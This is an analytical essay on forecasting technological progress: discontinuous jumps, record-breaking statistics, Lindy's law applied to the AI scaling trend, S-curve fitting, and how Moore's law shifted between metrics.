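AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years by dividing the size of an advance by the average rate of progress before it, then subtracting the years that passed since the previous data point. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* provides a clear example. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at 93 kelvins. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvins would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the jump equals 140 years of progress at that rate.

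The number of years of progress a jump represents depends on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts treated the temperature trend as linear. If the temperature had instead been growing exponentially, by 2.9 percent a year, the same jump would equal only about 34 years of progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, roughly five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. Warships of the period were growing along an even steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

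Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them easier to find in slow trends. At 0.02 a year, the rate for aluminium, an improvement of 22 percent equals ten years of progress, and a factor of about 7 equals a century. At the rate for transistors, a ten-year jump requires a factor of about 150, and a century-long jump requires a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The absence of century-long jumps in fast-moving technologies is therefore weak evidence of how evenly they progress.

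Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed years, it counts no discontinuity if nothing happens for a hundred years and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once. A metric can therefore move entirely in leaps without a discontinuity, as long as the leaps only bring it back to its trend line.

### Ten jumps worth more than a century

The sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020.

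| Event | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any object | 227 |
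| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

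Some of these jumps came from technologies that had been improving gradually. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but ships kept the Atlantic speed record because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. When planes reached that range in 1919, the record jumped to reflect years of gains in their speed, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that missiles followed the same pattern, and that someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the 1957 jump.

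Other jumps depend on a narrow metric. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. None of the ten events is a jump in unit cost, although AI Impacts examined only a few cost series.

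### How common are large jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, clear jump. But AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, gathering about 90 suggestions from acquaintances and readers, offering a bounty for more, and searching for images of abrupt graphs, so it describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump in any year of its record, yet such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

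Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't made with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called the jump "big" in 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent). Jumps were still common in this list, which suggests that the choice of cases was not the only reason the AI Impacts study found so many.

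Sempere's yearly rate is also higher, at about 1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the AI Impacts trends that had a large, clear jump. His rate is based on the technologies that had a big jump, excluding printing. Their jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. Much of the difference comes from the starting date, since some AI Impacts records include thousands of years of very slow change.

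Sempere mostly relied on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. A reply from the AI Impacts project supports this. The project had investigated eight of his 50 technologies, seven of which he had listed as plausible big jumps, and had found discontinuities in only three. If the same share of his 12 big jumps held up, about 10 percent of the 50 technologies would have a big jump. Sempere settled on roughly that figure for jumps that would meet the AI Impacts standard, though he thought the standard too strict. For example, it leaves out the fall in book prices after the invention of printing because the price data are ambiguous.

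Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that large jumps are rare where people are working hard to improve something. A big research effort splits into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If a process has ten equally expensive steps and an invention makes one free, the total cost falls by only 10 percent. If the problems are instead alternative routes to the same goal, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent advances, whose ups and downs tend to average out. Researchers also try the easiest and most rewarding ideas first, leaving fewer big surprises for later.

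The AI Impacts data fit this argument in one respect. Features of individual products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. Grace also found more jumps in secondary features than in measures of an activity's main purpose. But she left open whether effort makes jumps less likely, and the data don't measure effort directly.

The evidence for the low base rate that Shah and colleagues cite is also weaker than it looks. They credit the conclusion to Grace, in words that closely match AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. That page describes jumps of more than ten years' progress as rare, based on about five verified examples, and notes that the investigation was unfinished. The later count was 15 clear cases, and Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought,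 "though still not that common".

Shah and colleagues allow for exceptions, including a new paradigm with different problems and a different rate of progress. Nuclear fission and the ceramic superconductors were arguably such paradigms, so the exception covers some of the most important jumps on record. Their claim also concerns progress relative to inputs such as research effort and computing power. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. A jump that follows a surge in spending is consistent with their claim but would still break a trend plotted against time.

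The evidence suggests that century-sized jumps are too rare to expect in a typical ten-year forecast. Sempere's rate of 1 percent a year applies only to technologies that jump at some point, and even that is well below the rate at which trends stopped in the plateau catalogue, about 4 percent a year.

### Small steps in electronic components

Smaller jumps are much more common. Most of the runs of rapid improvement that M'Hamdi and Jeong found in electronic components lasted a single year. They set the threshold for rapid improvement at about 26 percent, but the result hardly depends on that choice. With thresholds anywhere from 12 percent to a doubling, between 72 and 83 percent of the runs lasted one year.

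M'Hamdi and Jeong also measured how much improvement followed a substantial advance. In 73 three-year periods that began with one, the first year supplied an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Perfectly steady progress would have put 33 percent in each year. Part of the difference arises because every period was chosen to start with an unusually good year. Missing data can also exaggerate the jumps by crediting several years of improvement to one. They did not compare their results with a model of smooth but noisy progress, so 79.3 percent probably overstates how uneven progress was.

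Steps of this kind can be hard to see in a long record. Suppose a metric stays flat for seven years, doubles overnight, and repeats this pattern for 42 years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of its yearly values has an r² of 0.97, far above the 0.7 that Magee and colleagues required for a good fit. An industry's average cost can also hide steps, because it combines many products and processes that improve at different times.

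M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict when the steps would come. For 204 capabilities, they compared a model that used only a capability's history with one that also used 20 measures of the market, such as the number of products and competition between manufacturers. They tested both on each year from 2005 to 2023. Given one case in which an advance occurred and one in which it did not, the model with market data gave the higher probability to the correct case about 4 percentage points less often than the model without it. It did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident. An advance occurred in only four of the 40 cases to which it gave a 30 to 40 percent chance. The market data did not include prices or sales, so information about demand might still help.

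### How long until the next record?

If every attempt to beat a record were an independent draw from the same distribution, each of the first n attempts would be equally likely to be the best. The latest would therefore be a record with probability 1/n, a classical result that *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) credits to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The expected number of records would grow like the logarithm of n: about 5 after 100 attempts, 10 after 10,000 and 14 after a million. At the other extreme, if everyone could build on the current best and always had the same chance of improving it, the expected number of records would grow in proportion to n.

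In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that real records accumulate at a rate between these two. They analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. Most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record, and records tended to come in clusters. About 85 percent of the attempts came from data science competitions on one website, but the same patterns appeared in every field.

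Yin and Wang explain the clusters with a model in which some attempts start from scratch and others change one component of the current best solution. After each success, the search moves to another component, where improvements may be easier to find, so one record often leads to more. In some programming competitions, participants could see the leading solutions only at certain times, and they set about 2.3 times as many records during those times.

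The model also implies that the longer a record has stood, the longer it is likely to last. For all but the longest waits, the chance that the further wait for a new record is more than t times the time since the last one is 1/(1 + t). If the last record was set 100 attempts ago, there is an even chance of a new one within the next 100 attempts, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 900.

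These waits are measured in attempts, and waits in years may be very different. Suppose the total number of attempts grows by 20 percent a year. Even if every attempt is an independent draw, records then arrive at a steady average of one every five and a half years, because the extra attempts make up for each attempt's falling chance of setting a record. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured time in years and found only a slight tendency for advances to become less likely the longer it had been since the last one. This tendency disappeared when they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate.

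### Reading a flat stretch or a jump

The 204 component capabilities had 270 substantial advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about one per capability every nine years. If the chance of an advance is 11 percent every year, 56 percent of five-year stretches contain no substantial advance even though the trend is intact. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such a trend has ended should therefore raise that to only about 31 percent after five years without an advance.

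The same five years without a fall in cost would be much stronger evidence of a change in trend for transistors. With the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond found, the chance of this happening is well under one in a thousand, even with correlated shocks.

A jump also doesn't clearly signal faster progress afterward. Fifteen of the AI Impacts trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace tentatively concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. But the 14 cases show only that changes of rate usually come with jumps, and they don't show how often a jump brings a change of rate. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities in all, so most jumps did not mark a new rate unless those 15 trends changed rate many times.

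An apparent acceleration can be brief. AI Impacts estimates that after the jump of 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, 14 times the old rate. By 1993 the record was about 133 kelvins. Another 30 years at that rate would have brought it to about 304 kelvins (31°C). Instead, the record for materials not under extreme pressure stayed at 133 kelvins for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

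## Does a trend's age tell us how much longer it will last?

The hazard of about 4 percent a year, estimated from the plateaus that AI Impacts catalogued, is the same for a trend of any age. Another approach, known as Lindy's law or the Lindy effect, uses only the age. If something has lasted seven years and we know nothing else about it, we should expect it to last about seven more. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians traded theories about how long television careers would last. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the mathematical version to a 1982 book by Benoît Mandelbrot.

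### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached much the same rule when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and he had no reason to think he was seeing it at a special point in its history. If his visit came at a random moment, it had a 50 percent chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's remaining time would then be between a third of its age and three times its age. Gott therefore gave it a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, and in 1993 he published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

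The same reasoning gives a survival formula. Let a be a trend's age and T its total lifetime. If we observe it at a random moment, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t). The chance of that is

P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t).

This formula gives a ten-year-old trend a 50 percent chance of lasting another ten years, a 25 percent chance of lasting another 30, and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 90. Yin and Wang's model of record-breaking leads to the same formula for the wait until the next record, counted in attempts instead of years.

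Gott usually gives a 95 percent range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. He tested this range on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 paper came out, and on the 313 world leaders then in power. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that the range was correct for all 40 shows that had closed by then, and for 295 of the 312 leaders for whom the result was known.

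These results are weaker support than they seem. Suppose someone guesses every year that a man will live for as many more years as he has already lived. If he dies at 80, every guess before 40 was too low and every guess after 40 was too high. Ord shows that the guesses balance in this way whatever the true pattern of lifetimes. They can still be very inaccurate, since a 70-year-old has little chance of reaching 140.

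The physicist Carlton Caves made this objection with a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined because his formula was meant for a random dog, not for dogs picked for their age. All six had died by 2008.

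Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains that the random-moment argument is valid only for something whose age we haven't looked up. Once we know that its age is a, its chance of lasting another t years depends on how many things of that kind reach age a, and how many of those go on to reach a + t. If S(t) is the share that last at least t years, that chance is S(a + t)/S(a). This equals a/(a + t) only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, a pattern with no typical lifetime. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best available when we can't identify any relevant time scale, but that we can usually identify one.

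### Dating the AI trend

Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the law should be the default for anyone who doesn't claim to understand what drives a trend. His example is a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the next hour is quite likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, one is very unlikely.

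People often say that the current era of AI progress, in which developers have trained ever larger models on more data, began in 2019. If so, the trend was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is then 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent.

Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. The trend could instead start in 2012, when the success of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest, turned many researchers towards deep learning. It could also start in 2024. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) treats reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, as a separate technology that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Alexander's list of landmarks, in Astral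 Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also includes 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts at least 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 13% | 58% |
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 17% |

The right start date depends on what counts as the trend lasting. If the rate of improvement has to stay constant, the trend's age is counted from its most recent break. If any improvement counts, the trend could date back to the first neural networks in the 1950s, and at about 70 years old it would have an 88 percent chance of lasting ten more. The same definition has to determine when the trend ends. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, which includes speeding up, so his 22 percent is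 not the chance that AI progress stalls.

The forecast also depends on whether a trend's age equals its average or its median remaining life. Ord points out that it can't equal both. Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median in the formula he uses. The average is infinite, because the chance of surviving falls so slowly. If the average remaining life equals the age a instead, the chance of lasting t more years becomes (a/(a + t))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40 percent chance of ending within two years, nearly double Alexander's figure, and only a 17 percent chance of lasting another ten.

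Finally, 2026 may not be a random moment in the trend. Gott says he wouldn't use his formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. People may likewise ask how long a trend will last because it has just become impressive, which would make the formula underestimate how long it will last. If they ask because they suspect the trend is slowing, the estimate would be too high.

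### Constant or falling hazard?

Under the age rule, a trend that is a years old has a hazard of 1/a per year, which is 14 percent at seven years and 5 percent at twenty. The table compares the rule with a constant hazard of 3.9 percent.

| Age of the trend | Chance of 10 more years, constant hazard | Chance of 10 more years, age rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 17% |
| 7 | 68% | 41% |
| 20 | 68% | 67% |
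| 50 | 68% | 83% |

The two methods agree for trends about 20 years old. They disagree most about young ones, which include most of the trends in AI.

The hazard can appear to fall with age even if no individual trend becomes more secure. Suppose half of all trends are fragile, with a hazard of 20 percent a year, and half are robust, with a hazard of 2 percent. The average hazard is 11 percent at first. After ten years most of the fragile trends have ended, and the average among the survivors is 4.6 percent. After 20 years it is 2.5 percent. The older a trend is, the more likely it is to be one of the robust ones.

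Ord shows that this sorting can produce the age rule itself. If a trend has a constant hazard k, its chance of lasting t years is exp(−kt). If k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K, averaging over all the possible values gives

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt).

Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), so S(a + t)/S(a) is close to a/(a + t). A weaker version of the effect holds even if each hazard rises with age, provided the rise is slower than exponential. In this version, older things have longer left, but not necessarily as long as they have already lasted. Human mortality rises roughly exponentially in later life, which may be why the effect does not apply to people.

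The effect also weakens if every trend faces some minimum hazard. If wars, recessions and fuel shocks give every trend a hazard of at least 2 percent a year, no trend can have more than an 82 percent chance of lasting another decade, whereas the age rule would give a century-old trend a 91 percent chance.

How much a trend's age matters therefore depends on how much trends differ from one another. If they all had the same hazard, one trend's survival would barely change the estimate of that hazard. Adding 20 years without a stop to the catalogue's 460 years of progress would lower the estimate only from 3.9 to 3.75 percent.

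To test which method is more accurate, we would need many trends with known starting dates, followed until they ended. For each age, we could then divide the number of trends that ended by the total number of years that trends of that age were observed. This rate would be the same at 10 years as at 40 if the hazard is constant, but a quarter as high at 40 under the age rule. The cost databases are little help because most of their records are short and begin after the technology did.

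We can do a rough version of this count with the dates AI Impacts gives for its plateaus. The table leaves out the first five years of each period of progress, so it uses the constant hazard estimated without those years, which is 5.2 percent.

| Age of the period of progress | Years observed | Stops | Stops expected, constant hazard | Stops expected, age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 years | 99 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
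| 10 to 20 years | 113 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Over 20 years | 134 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Neither method fits well. The constant hazard predicts too few stops between 10 and 20 years and too many after that, though with numbers this small the mismatch could be chance. The age rule predicts nearly three times as many stops before year ten as actually occurred, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some of that gap may come from the data, because short bursts of progress are easy to overlook and some trends were older than they appear. Steam plants, for example, were already improving before their series begins in 1920. The last row is based on only five periods of progress.

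In the catalogue, an estimated 59 percent of the periods that lasted more than seven years continued for another ten, allowing for those still running when the data ended. This is between the 41 percent predicted by Lindy's law and the 68 percent predicted by a constant hazard. The catalogue therefore gives some support to the idea that very old trends are more likely to continue, but little support for giving young trends odds as low as Lindy's law does.

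### Extrapolation against knowledge of causes

Gott accepts that better information gives better forecasts. When his paper came out, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the formula predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Using data on earlier presidents' terms narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the chances of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, which included the 2,795 days Clinton went on to serve.

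Alexander agrees that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. We can predict an epidemic, for example, if we know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it. The disagreement is about how often forecasters know such things, and how much weight to give a plain extrapolation when they know only some of them.

Defenders of extrapolation argue that looking at causes makes forecasters too pessimistic. Forecasters can see how each known driver of a trend could run out, but they leave out drivers that nobody has noticed, methods that nobody has invented, and the incentives to look for a new method when the old one stops working. Alexander gives two examples. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that solar installations would level off, but both trends continued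 for years. The "floor costs" in climate models were a similar mistake, since solar prices kept falling below them.

Sceptics ask which kinds of trends extrapolation has worked for, since it is as easy to find cases where it failed as cases where the doubters were wrong. A forecast that extended Spain's economic growth for ten years from the eve of the 2008 financial crisis, for example, would have been far too optimistic. They also doubt that new methods will arrive on time. If long-run progress is a series of S-curves, the next one may not start before the last one flattens. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no government or company had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

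The hindcasts partly answer the sceptics' question. Extrapolation has worked fairly well up to about ten years ahead for the unit costs of products that were already improving. In Sood and colleagues' test, it predicted the best products' specifications less accurately than assuming no change did, and it would have failed badly for American coal power after 1970. Nobody has shown which of these classes AI capability belongs to.

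Knowing the causes of a trend seems to help most when it identifies a limit that forecasters can confirm without looking at the trend. The two-term rule was written down, and the efficiency limit of a steam plant follows from its temperature and pressure. The solar cost floors had no such support. Forecasters also need to know when a limit will take effect. Oil in the ground is finite, yet predictions of an imminent peak in world production have failed for decades.

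Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some dangerous level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they reject Lindy's law. This is a fair reply to someone who merely asserts that all exponentials flatten. But Lindy's law also counts against confidently extending the trend, because it gives a trend dated from 2019 a 59 percent chance of changing shape within ten years.

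### Why an S-curve's turning point is hard to see coming

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why an S-curve fitted to a trend before its turning point usually fails to predict when the trend will flatten. The turning point is when absolute growth is fastest. In a logistic curve, it comes at half the ceiling, so only one doubling is left.

The logistic curve follows the equation

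y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y,

where y is the current level, y′ is its rate of change, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. Early on, the ceiling hardly matters. Take two curves that start at 1 with k = 0.5 a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After four years they stand at 6.9 and 7.3, a gap smaller than the ordinary yearly fluctuation in solar module prices. After 20 years they stand at about 100 and 957. Early data are informative about k but not about L, and after the turning point the reverse is true.

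The logistic formula is also only one possible shape. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, and then slow. Before that point, even unlimited, perfectly accurate data couldn't reveal the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would still produce a precise estimate of the ceiling, but only because the formula assumes that growth starts slowing at once and by a fixed rule.

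Fitted S-curves tend to err by placing the turning point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current level, because a few disappointing data points look like the start of the flattening. When Sandberg and colleagues refitted the curve each day of a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Real forecasts have erred in the same direction. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times higher. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to measurements of AI capability by the research group METR, and their estimated turning point was June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

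A fitted turning point near the present is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow, though it doesn't show that growth will continue. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound in most cases. Their main remedy is to use knowledge from outside the series, such as the fact that a disease can't infect more people than there are. Once the ceiling is known, the distance already covered helps a forecaster estimate when growth will slow, though the forecaster also needs to know whether the second half of the curve mirrors the first. For most technologies, and for AI capability in particular, nobody has an independent estimate of the ceiling.

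## Do the longest-running trends depend on changed metrics and joined-up technologies?

A technology's ceiling matters less to its users if another technology can take over when the first stops improving. Several of the longest trends on record are stitched trends, which join successive technologies, and sometimes successive performance metrics, into one curve. How long such a trend has lasted depends on which technologies and metrics its compilers chose to join. Moore's law in its original sense, about computer chips, is the best-documented case of a changing metric.

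### How Moore's law changed

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, tracked the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each one, because the chip itself costs about the same to make. But a more crowded chip is more likely to have a defect that ruins it, so beyond some number the cost per component rises. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His trend line went through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

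Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) plotted the most complex chips instead of those with the lowest cost per component. He also worked out where the growth in components per chip since 1959 had come from. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these gave a 640-fold increase, equivalent to a doubling every 1.7 years. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less space. Moore expected at most another factor of four from that source, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980.

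The management researcher Ethan Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as a series of different laws that replaced one another. In 1975, Moore based his prediction of when growth would slow on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which packed components almost as tightly as possible. The chip failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore was right about the slower rate, but his forecasts of the number of components were too high.

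Historians disagree about whether even the 1965 forecast came true. Mollick calls it quite accurate, but Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, calls it wrong because the chip Moore used as evidence stored 16,384 bits and did not contain 64,000 components. Moore's graph shows the chip with about 32,000 components. If that is correct, the forecast was off by one doubling after ten years, which is a very good result. The change of metric is a bigger problem, since the most complex chip of 1975 was probably not the cheapest per component.

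Moore's 1975 graph also has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that hardly any products of those years had come close to the limit of what was possible. Mollick points out that including them would have made the trend much less regular. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in 1977 without explaining how Moore had chosen the chips, so readers saw nearly 20 years of unbroken growth. By 1979 Moore was presenting the line as a limit on complexity, and most of the recent Intel chips on his graph had between a tenth and a thousandth of the complexity it allowed.

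### Versions with different end dates

The most popular version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore said he never gave that figure. David House, a colleague at Intel, got it by combining Moore's two-year doubling with rising clock speeds. Writers later applied the 18 months to processor speed, the power of whole computers and the price of computing. Each of these is a separate claim with its own track record.

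| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Components per chip at minimum cost double every year | Interrupted after 1966, over by about 1976 |
| Components on the most complex chips double every two years | Close for memory chips until the 1990s, slower after 1998 |
| Processor speed doubles every 18 months | Intel's speed ratings doubled about every three years from 1971 to 1995 |
| Price of computing halves every 18 months | Desktop computers took 42 months from 1976 to 1989, and 16 months from 1994 to 1999 |
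| Computations per unit of energy double every 19 months | Held on average from 1946 to 2009, but slowed after about 2000 |

Mollick uses the gap in Moore's graph to date the interruption in the first row. He also fitted a curve to transistors per square millimetre for 43 memory-chip products from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found a doubling time of 26 months. This metric leaves out the contribution of larger chips. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates slowdowns in memory-chip capacity to 1998 and 2006. Clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s because faster chips produced too much heat, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing.

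The two-year version appears to fit Intel's processors very well if we compare only the first and last chips in Tuomi's data. The count rose from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 24 or 25 months. Doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion. Between those years, however, Tuomi found successive doubling times of 22, 33 and 54 months. The count then rose sharply when designers moved fast memory, which had often been on separate chips, onto the processor. In 1998 this change raised the count for one Intel model from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months. The count per chip therefore grew faster than the number of transistors in the whole computer.

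Tuomi concludes that no common version of the law was ever valid, but the price data fit the law better than he suggests. In the estimates he cites, quality-adjusted desktop computer prices fell by about 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, apparently by using the formula for growth rather than decline. The correct times are 42, 20 and 16 months, so the 18-month version failed at first, came close in the early 1990s and then held for several years. Another estimate he cites, of 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, implies a halving time of 45 months, so whether the law held also depends on how economists adjust for quality.

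Because Moore's law has so many versions, people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the law has ended. In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered it dead, while Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, did not, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Moore's law*. Both could be right if one was referring to the cost of computing and the other to the number of components.

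The names of manufacturing processes are an even less reliable metric. A name such as "250 nanometres" once described the size of a real feature on the chip, but from the late 1990s the names increasingly differed from the sizes. In a process sold as "5-nanometre", the gates that switch neighbouring transistors on and off are about 50 nanometres apart. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7", to bring its names into line with its competitors'. Taken literally, the change from 10 to 7 would mean twice as many transistors in the same area, but the renaming did not make the transistors smaller.

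### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Technologies joined into one series can form a long exponential trend even if none of them improves for long. For example, suppose four hypothetical technologies, A to D, follow logistic curves with an initial growth rate of 0.5 a year. Their ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and they reach half of those ceilings in years 5, 15, 25 and 35. The last column shows the envelope, which is the performance of the best technology at each time.

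| Year | A | B | C | D | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.7 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | under 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 5.5 | 92 |
| 25 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 924 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 999 | 9,241 | 9,241 |

From year 5 to year 35, the best available performance rises tenfold every ten years. A straight line fits the logarithms of the seven values from that period with an r² of 0.99, although each of the first three technologies led for only about ten years.

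The line is straight only because the technologies arrive at equal intervals and each ceiling is ten times higher than the last. On a logarithmic scale, the envelope would bend upward if the intervals shrank and downward if they grew. Extending the envelope therefore assumes that new technologies will keep arriving at equal intervals, and it is hard to tell from the curve whether they will. Between years 35 and 40, performance grows by a factor of 1.8, as it did before B, C and D took over. In year 40, the slowdown therefore looks like another pause, even if there is no fifth technology and progress is nearly over.

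Hard drives may be a real example. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly's essay in The Technium, describes the long rise in their storage density as a series of shorter, overlapping trends with slightly different slopes.

### Computing since 1850

The longest computing trend that joins several technologies starts with people doing sums by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compiled data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to microprocessors. After inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, an average rate of 0.19 a year, or a halving every 3.6 years.

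That average doesn't describe any part of the record well, because Nordhaus found a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Between the successive periods he compared, the rate was 0.01 to 0.05 a year up to the 1940s and 0.29 to 0.74 a year afterwards. A forecaster in 1939 who extended a fall of 3 percent a year to 2006 would have expected costs to drop by a factor of less than eight. The typical machine of 2000 to 2006 was several hundred billion times cheaper per calculation than the typical machine of 1900 to 1939.

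Nordhaus also had to join different metrics, because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. For the earliest machines he used the time taken to add two numbers, for later ones instructions per second and similar measures, and for the most recent ones sets of programs that included chess and fluid dynamics. He lacked the data to weight these tasks by their importance to users. His estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three. That is small compared with a factor of 7 trillion, but over 40 years it amounts to nearly 3 percent a year, about the same as the rate of progress before the war.

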